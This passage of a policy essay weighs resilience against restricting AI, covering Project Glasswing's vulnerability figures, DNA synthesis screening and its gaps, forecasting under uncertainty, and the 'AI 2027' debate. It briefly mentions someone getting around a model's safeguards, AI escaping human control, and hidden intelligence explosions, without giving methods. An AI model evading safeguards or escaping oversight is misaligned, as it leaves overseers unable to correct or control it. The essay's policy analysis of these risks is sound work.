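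The temporary restriction on Fable 5 in June went further, because the government intervened in a product's public release. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no specifics. Amazon's cloud business had apparently alerted them. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Nobody had settled who had authority to decide, so the White House, intelligence agencies, Anthropic and its cloud providers seem to have improvised.

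Narayanan and Kapoor use three tests for whether an intervention is extraordinary: whether it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The Fable 5 restriction seems to meet all three. The commission's 2024 programme would meet none of them if Congress only funded willing companies.

A milder executive order in June rejected licences for new models and set up a voluntary 30-day period in which companies could give the government early access for classified testing. However, The Cairo Review reports that some AI executives now believe the government expects early access, and a voluntary scheme works much like a licence if companies are afraid to refuse. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further, mentioning "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" if companies approach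 superintelligence.

The Cairo Review expects AI labs to remain private while the US government treats them more and more like strategic infrastructure, unless a sudden leap in capability or a crisis changes the politics. It also warns that every time Washington interferes with a release, customers have more reason to choose open-weight models that the government cannot withdraw, many of the best of which are Chinese.

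## Resilience as the alternative to restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both nonproliferation and a central AGI project, so they need another way to address the harm people could do with capable AI. They propose resilience, an idea they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A hospital with its own generators is resilient in this sense because it can keep its patients alive during a power cut it could not prevent.

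Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three other ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, but Marchant and Stevens argue that neither suits AI, because it is hard to identify a system's risks before people use it. Liability makes companies pay afterwards, but courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Resilience also requires work in advance, but that work aims to limit damage, whichever system causes it.

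In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience should stop shocks from turning into harm. If thieves stole the weights of a model that could help bioterrorists, for example, nobody would have been hurt yet, and good defences might still prevent harm.

### Four groups of policies

The essay sorts resilience policies into four groups:

- Protecting society in general. Governments would strengthen things that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
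- Building the capacity to respond. This includes research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI, and international cooperation.
- Defending against particular risks. Examples are early warning systems, incentives for software developers to use AI against attackers, compulsory reporting of AI accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
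- Spreading AI and authority over it. Governments would promote competition, including through open-weight models, make AI widely available for defence, and have several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe every group of policies except the last as "no regret", meaning they would help whatever happens with AI. They hope people who fear superintelligence will support these too. They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

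A government can reverse most policies in the last group. It can merge two regulators or stop subsidising competition, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. A government unsure which future it faces therefore has reason to be more careful about open release than about the other policies.

Vetted access is a possible compromise. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a three-tier programme that Anthropic announced in October 2026. The least restricted tier is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Defenders get the capability, and Anthropic can still withdraw it. But Anthropic and the US government jointly decide who gets into that tier, which is the kind of concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

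### Defences outside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this cannot be the main defence because a model often lacks the context to recognise harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to trick an employee into giving up a password. The criminal asks for a summary of public social media profiles, then for a persuasive email. Both requests are ordinary, and the criminal's code connects them outside the model. The best defences are therefore email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

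This is a good argument about the model, but the company that hosts the model can review everything an account does over several weeks and close the account. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer, so outside defences matter most where models are openly available.

### Cybersecurity: finding flaws and fixing them

A new capability can give an advantage to either attackers or defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should try to shift that advantage towards defenders. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what makes it fail. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders funded much of the tools' development and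 can use them better because they have deeper access to their own systems.

Suppose a fuzzer can find 100 flaws in a program. If the developer runs it first and repairs them all, an attacker with the same fuzzer finds nothing. If the developer has repaired only 10 when the attacker starts, the attacker has 90 to choose from. Equal access to the tool helps defenders only if they can fix flaws quickly enough.

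Narayanan and Kapoor credit bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), safer operating systems, automated testing and better patching with containing the computer worms of the early internet. They acknowledge that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think government action might have reduced the damage. AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. Language models can also turn a flaw into a working attack, which automated testing tools called fuzzers mostly could not do, so attackers now need less skill.

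#### Project Glasswing

The largest test of AI-assisted defence so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. CNA reported that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, though the figure comes from Anthropic's own survey of the partners.

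There is more public information on the open-source scan. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), and a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). All of them start from Anthropic's numbers. The disclosed column counts reports to maintainers in May and entries in Anthropic's public ledger after that.

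| Date | Possible flaws found | Disclosed | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September 2026 | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 |
| Early November 2026 | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger. At that rate, maintainers would need decades to repair the flaws already listed. The true position is probably better, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and they cannot fix flaws that Anthropic has not yet told them about. Many findings may also not be real or important. CNA puts the number of verified flaws from Anthropic's own scanning at 5,500 by October, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

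Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic controls the data. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy" about figures showing so few patches, and that the company was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck, another critic, sells information about software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

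Even so, the shortage of people to make repairs looks real. According to a report on longform.social, Anthropic said in May that several maintainers were short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Maintainers were also receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports. Demirer and colleagues found the same bottleneck in ordinary software, where AI sped up writing code much more than releasing it. Governments would probably help more by paying for repairs than by funding bug bounties, which bring in more reports.

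Paid repair work seems to go faster. IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). They adapt each fix to the old version a customer still runs, so the customer does not have to upgrade first. The companies did not disclose which libraries were affected, how severe the flaws were or how long the work took, so the achievement is hard to judge. Small schools are more likely than banks to be outside the programme, and organisations outside it have to wait for a public fix.

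So far, attackers do not seem to have made much use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck could attribute 442 publicly catalogued flaws to the company, and knew of attacks using only two of them. But attackers may be using flaws that nobody has catalogued, and the best open-weight models were only months behind Mythos Preview.

Defenders have little time even when everyone follows the disclosure rules. Anthropic describes an industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If an open-weight model with similar abilities arrives four months after the closed one, a flaw found on the first day and published at 90 days would become public about a month before attackers could find it themselves. Under the same 90-day deadline, a flaw found two months later would still be unpublished when the open-weight model arrived.

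Glasswing also makes resilience and restriction harder to separate, since it gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and call Glasswing important but insufficient.

### Biosecurity: screening DNA orders

Biological attacks require physical materials, which gives defenders a different way to defend against them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may make information easier to get, but that attackers must still obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to write down. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

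Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, companies that screen their orders compare each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. The article warns that one lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone, and it puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34 percent.

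#### American policy

The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding in a 2024 framework. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline.

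Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the requirements. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also confirm customers' identities, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

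The main gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but noted that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too.

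Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research, and they have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States. The rules might then reach some Chinese companies without a treaty, but not suppliers with no American customers.

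#### What imperfect screening can do

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to be screening by 2030. It also aims for 90 percent of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and that 90 percent of those catch a particular dangerous one, so that about 72 percent of all suppliers would stop it. An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63 percent chance of getting the order from at least one (1 − 0.72³) and a 98 percent chance of being flagged by at least one (1 − 0.28³). Screening at this level would often fail to block a determined attacker. Its value would come mostly from alerting the police, which makes the reporting requirement in the new American policy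 more important than it looks.

The calculation assumes that attackers cannot tell which suppliers are lax. Sentinel Bio therefore wants to keep some uncertainty about who screens well. An attacker who knew the weakest supplier would order from it first and never trigger an alarm.

#### Whether these defences keep pace

The best evidence that defence can keep up comes from a study published in *Science* in October 2025. Researchers showed in computer tests that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. The researchers did not show that the designs were dangerous, and an attacker would not warn the companies first. Still, a few companies could repair the software for many suppliers at once, which is much easier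 than patching the systems of thousands of hospitals.

Tracking dangerous materials is less advanced. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological samples but have no standard protocols for identifying them, and that officials have found unlicensed laboratories by accident.

The need for practical skill may also protect people less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. In a 2025 trial, chatbots failed to help novices in a laboratory. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, so the novices' lack of skill was not the only obstacle. Better models could correct the advice.

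Britain has spent more directly on the problem through its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab, which is too new to have results, aims to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### Thompson's objection

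Thompson lists earlier contests between attack and defence, such as locks and lockpicks, that settled into a new balance without disaster. He is not confident that AI will do the same. In their May 2026 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his reason as being that AI's risks are emergent, meaning that abilities appear that even the developers did not expect. He fears that AI could quickly become dangerous in many new fields, and thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

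This objection to resilience is strongest where nobody has prepared. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that people can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA, but the United States still lacks universal screening of synthetic DNA orders. If a model turned out to be dangerous in a field nobody had considered, there might be no filter or checkpoint. General preparation, such as spare hospital capacity, would help with some surprises but not all.

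Restricting models has a similar problem, since a government cannot ban a model for an ability that nobody has noticed. But withholding a model gives testers more time to find such abilities, and a company can withdraw a hosted model when something goes wrong. Thompson's argument therefore supports gradual, reversible releases more than it supports broad government control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extraordinary interventions need strong justification. Their three tests are whether an intervention responds to anticipated harm, restricts people not responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal government. The more of these tests it meets, the stronger the justification must be. Precaution is harder to justify if a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, would address the same risk.

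They give the example of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Through the normal legislative process, Congress eventually passed a version that targeted only people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own biosecurity proposals do not pass these tests. Compulsory DNA screening acts mostly on anticipated harm, and it burdens suppliers and researchers who have done nothing wrong. The November policy also came from the White House, because Congress had not passed either bill. Screening is still easier to defend than a ban on releasing a model, because it is more precise and honest customers lose very little. But both are precautionary, so Narayanan and Kapoor cannot rule out restrictions on AI models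 for that reason alone.

### Who would build it

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs many more people to act than nonproliferation does. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to work together, and hospitals and local governments need warnings and help improving their defences. They say American state capacity has been "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism", and call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. They think this makes extraordinary measures tempting, because a president can order such measures alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

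The slow progress of DNA screening rules supports their diagnosis. Screening has had support from both parties and the leading AI companies, yet the government took 16 years to move from voluntary guidance to the current partial rule. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) reported in early October that suppliers still lacked the promised guidance 11 days before a new standard would require them to catch sequences by function, whether or not the sequences resemble a known threat. NIST's duties under the November policy depend on funding that it may not get.

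This is a serious problem for the argument for resilience over restriction. A policy that would work well in a capable state may be worse than a cruder one that the actual state can carry out. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving normal government would also help with every later technology, and that governments that fail to improve will end up with extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. But restrictions also need a capable state, since an export ban requires inspectors and a weak state will enforce it badly.

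### Whether there is enough time

The normal-technology forecast of slow change applies to organisations that have to adopt AI, not to attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match leading models within months. Their premises therefore imply that each defence has to be ready by the time the dangerous ability it guards against becomes widely available, which could be soon even if AI takes 30 years to transform the economy.

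The schedule for DNA screening is slow by that standard. The American policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI wants Congress to pass a broader law early in 2027 and the Commerce Department to issue rules within a year, so universal screening would probably not begin before 2028 even if Congress agreed. Sentinel Bio's targets are for 2030, the year by which Patel expects superintelligence.

Some defences can be ready much sooner than others. A few companies can update screening software or a browser, and intelligence agencies can share warnings within days. Slower defences depend on many separate groups with little money, such as schools, hospitals and volunteer programmers. More capable AI might speed up their repairs if it could write and test patches reliably enough that maintainers did not have to check each one.

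Some kinds of resilience can also reduce the value of a rival state's lead. Repairing software makes attacks harder for states as well as criminals, but DNA screening would not stop a government with its own laboratories. Isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks, as Fearon recommends, may be the most valuable defence against a decisive advantage, because a rival with superior AI could not then disable them. The armed forces could do this without waiting for Congress to agree on a DNA bill or for volunteers to work through Anthropic's ledger.

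## Choosing policy when the two views cannot be reconciled

Isolating nuclear command systems makes sense whether AI takes effect over decades or jumps ahead within a year, but few other measures are that easy to judge. Whether to ban open-weight models or slow down AI research depends heavily on how fast AI will change the world, and governments have to decide before anyone knows how fast that will be.

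### The argument against probabilities

One common method is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the policy with the best total. People who fear an AI catastrophe often reason this way, because even a small chance of human extinction produces a very large expected loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by calculating from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress, and no past event is much like extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have only their own judgement to go on.

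Those judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

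A forecaster's success at predicting elections tells us almost nothing about whether their 1 percent estimate for extinction should be one in a million, so a good track record does not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the two answered different questions and a judge scored them by the square of their errors, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead. If they answered the same questions, each would need about 100,000 by a rough calculation, still far more than anyone makes.

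Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped a company from releasing an open-weight model would owe the company a stronger justification than a forecaster's intuition.

### Declining to give a number

These are strong objections to any particular figure, but a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to act or not act. Suppose a precaution costs C if the catastrophe was never going to happen, and prevents a loss of L if it was. With a probability p of catastrophe, the precaution is worthwhile on average when:

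p > C ÷ (C + L)

If the loss is 99 times the cost, the threshold is 1 percent. A government that accepts these values but rejects the precaution is acting as if p were below 1 percent, even if it never states a probability. The experts in the 2022 tournament would be divided over this precaution, but most would support one with a threshold of 0.1 percent. Rough forecasts can therefore justify a measure with a low threshold, unless nearly all the forecasters have overestimated the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they have, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study it.

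A government needs no probability estimate for a measure that pays for itself even without a catastrophe. C in the formula is then zero or negative, so the measure is worth taking at any p. The "no regret" policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay are meant to be of this kind. Looking for such policies is a good way to choose the first measures, but gives little guidance on expensive ones.

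The best reply in *AI as Normal Technology* is that L might be negative, because restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely by concentrating AI in a few hands. In that case, no probability of catastrophe would justify the restrictions. But this reply is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation, so if forecasts of AI catastrophe are too uncertain to support a ban, that uncertainty also weakens this argument against one.

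The principle of legitimacy has a similar problem. Banning a model limits its developer's freedom because of a disputed belief, but allowing it exposes everyone else to a possible danger because of the opposite belief, which is also disputed. Liberal states usually demand more justification for coercion than for inaction, for good reasons, but this is still a judgement about who should bear the risk.

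Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast. They call slow change the median outcome, which means faster outcomes are about as likely as slower ones. Their advice to spread AI widely for now depends on that forecast.

### Two worlds and four policies

The table shows what could go wrong with four policies in a world where AI spreads slowly and in one where AI research takes off.

| Policy | If AI spreads slowly | If AI research takes off |
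|---|---|---|
| Race to build AGI first | The state pays for a project with no finish line, and secrecy keeps firms from using its models | The winner loses control of its AI, or a frightened rival attacks first |
| Restrict who can obtain powerful AI | A few companies gain power, defenders lose tools, and rivals catch up within months anyway | One theft undoes the controls, or a company that still has the technology loses control of it |
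| Build resilience | Some defences go unused, and others come too late for schools and hospitals | The danger arrives before most defences, and nobody can recall the open-weight models already released |
| Slow AI-driven AI research | Some discoveries come later, and officials gain powers they may misuse | A rival that does not slow down takes the lead, or a laboratory carries on in secret |

The table leaves out what each policy prevents. Racing looks bad in both columns, but its supporters think a rival's victory would be worse than any outcome in the racing row. Someone who doubts that any state can gain a decisive advantage doesn't have that reason to accept the dangers of racing.

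If the normal-technology view is right, slowing AI-driven research should do little economic harm, because the speed of progress in AI methods would matter little to the economy. A laboratory that took two extra years to reach some capability would delay the benefits only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor have better grounds to object to the powers a government would need to enforce the delay than to the economic loss, since those powers might outlast the emergency.

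A government that wants to avoid the worst cell in the table must first decide which one that is, and people disagree. Those who expect a takeoff would probably say it is losing control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about concentrated power and about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or undermining democracy. Choosing the safest policy therefore requires a judgement about both likelihood and values.

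Some of the policies can be combined. A government can harden hospitals while limiting automated research, but it can't both race and slow down, or both ban and encourage open-weight models.

### The exchange with "AI 2027"

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027", the rapid-takeoff scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. They see the two as coherent worldviews with different accounts of how technology affects society, and warn that mixing them may produce an inconsistent view. Kokotajlo's group often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other worldview.

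Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that if their forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" is mistaken, it is more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. If so, planning for somewhat faster progress than they forecast would be a poor hedge. A government would need some measures designed for a world in which the forecast had failed completely.

A middle position may be easier to find than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. In the same essay, they write that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a person could consistently expect AI to change the economy slowly and still think that advanced AI will be hard to control. That person would want resilience, wide adoption of existing AI, and limits on the riskiest research.

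Narayanan and Kapoor hope measurement will narrow the dispute. They are turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to transform a field. They also note that when Kokotajlo forecast AI up to 2026 in a 2021 piece, his technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", while his predictions about society were mostly wrong. This supports their claim that social effects are harder to foresee, but it also suggests that at least one person who expects a takeoff can forecast the capabilities that would cause it.

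### What both sides accept

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo's group that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything people can do faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such a system came into use within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider that their view had failed or was no longer useful. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world,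 which takes time. Kokotajlo's group thinks it will probably arrive within the decade. Its three members gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both sides therefore expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with most people still in work and AI unable to discover new science independently. That last prediction already looks doubtful, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though it may still hold if mathematics doesn't count as science. Both sides also expected that partly automating AI research would not speed it up dramatically before strong AGI. METR later estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which is close to the limit of what they predicted.

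The agreement on policy does not depend on those dates. Both sides want:

- legal requirements for leading developers to disclose their safety measures, with regular independent audits;
- protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers;
- more technical expertise in government;
- research on alignment, meaning methods of training AI to behave as people intend, along with other controls in case alignment fails;
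- a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons;
- wider use of AI in the economy, though not as fast as possible everywhere.

They also agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen, but they accept that rapid gains hidden inside a company would be dangerous.

They still disagree about what to do if AI becomes much more capable than people. Kokotajlo's group thinks solving alignment will then be essential because other controls will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those other controls to remain important. In 2026 Kokotajlo and several co-authors released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which goes beyond the joint statement by laying out a plan for delaying superintelligence. Enforcing such a delay would probably require the central control over AI that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

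### Steps towards pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but the letter did not specify what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Under their proposal, officials and companies would decide in advance which automated research posed severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research, defences for society, or products that spread existing AI more widely.

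Fist and colleagues do not think the evidence yet justifies this. They want to prepare for a world in which a jump in ability like that of Claude Mythos might happen every week or day. They say that even with pacing, AI could improve much faster than it does now.

A rule that takes effect only if AI crosses a set threshold suits this dispute, because people who think AI will never cross it lose little by agreeing. But someone has to choose the threshold, as with the rule against closed-loop self-improvement that Narayanan favoured in September. If the threshold is too high, the rule might take effect only after the danger has arrived.

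IFP offers 23 recommendations that it considers worthwhile even if AI research never becomes fully automated. Many overlap with the joint statement, including laws on transparency and incident reporting, and at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give governments more options. Companies would have to cooperate, though, because much of the plan relies on information they now keep private.

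IFP also wants better ways to verify how companies and countries use their chips. One method is to infer the type of work from a data centre's power use. Another is to rerun a small sample of its computations and check that they match what the operator declared. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people work on such technology. IFP therefore proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team that cheats. Without good verification, a deal with China might require intrusive inspections or the closure of data centres, and pacing could turn into a complete pause.

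The recommendations on chips are more controversial. IFP says the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and is about eight months ahead, a longer lead than some others estimate. It thinks tighter export controls and measures against copying could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years, which would allow the United States to slow down without falling behind. However, seven months of that extension come from an estimate by American companies that would benefit from the measures.

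IFP's "low-regret" list includes export controls, which Narayanan and Kapoor class as nonproliferation, a kind of policy they expect to weaken resilience. China might also see an effort to gain two years as preparation for a race, whatever the American motive, and become less willing to accept limits. IFP expects the longer lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Either outcome is plausible, and both camps could more easily accept the proposal without the controls.

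### Why open models remain in dispute

The joint statement does not mention open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise on them is unlikely to work because releasing one has opposite effects depending on which view is right. If people are the main danger, open models help defenders and keep a few companies from controlling AI. If a superintelligence is the main danger, every copy of a model is another chance for someone to lose control of it.

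Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. Researchers can estimate an open model's "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. If a new model adds almost no risk, even people who fear a takeoff have little reason to stop its release. But this test is less useful for a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

Governments can also gather different evidence from open and closed models. Outside researchers can study an open model more closely, while a company that hosts a closed one can more easily see how people misuse it. A government that prefers one kind of evidence has therefore partly decided which type of model to favor.

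Delayed release might satisfy some people on both sides. A developer could let software companies and hospitals use the model to repair their systems before publishing its weights. This would not satisfy someone who fears that the model could escape human control, because a few months of repairs to other systems would not make the model safe to copy.

As long as most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, the US government can reduce the danger more by preparing defences for the next release than by banning American open-weight models.
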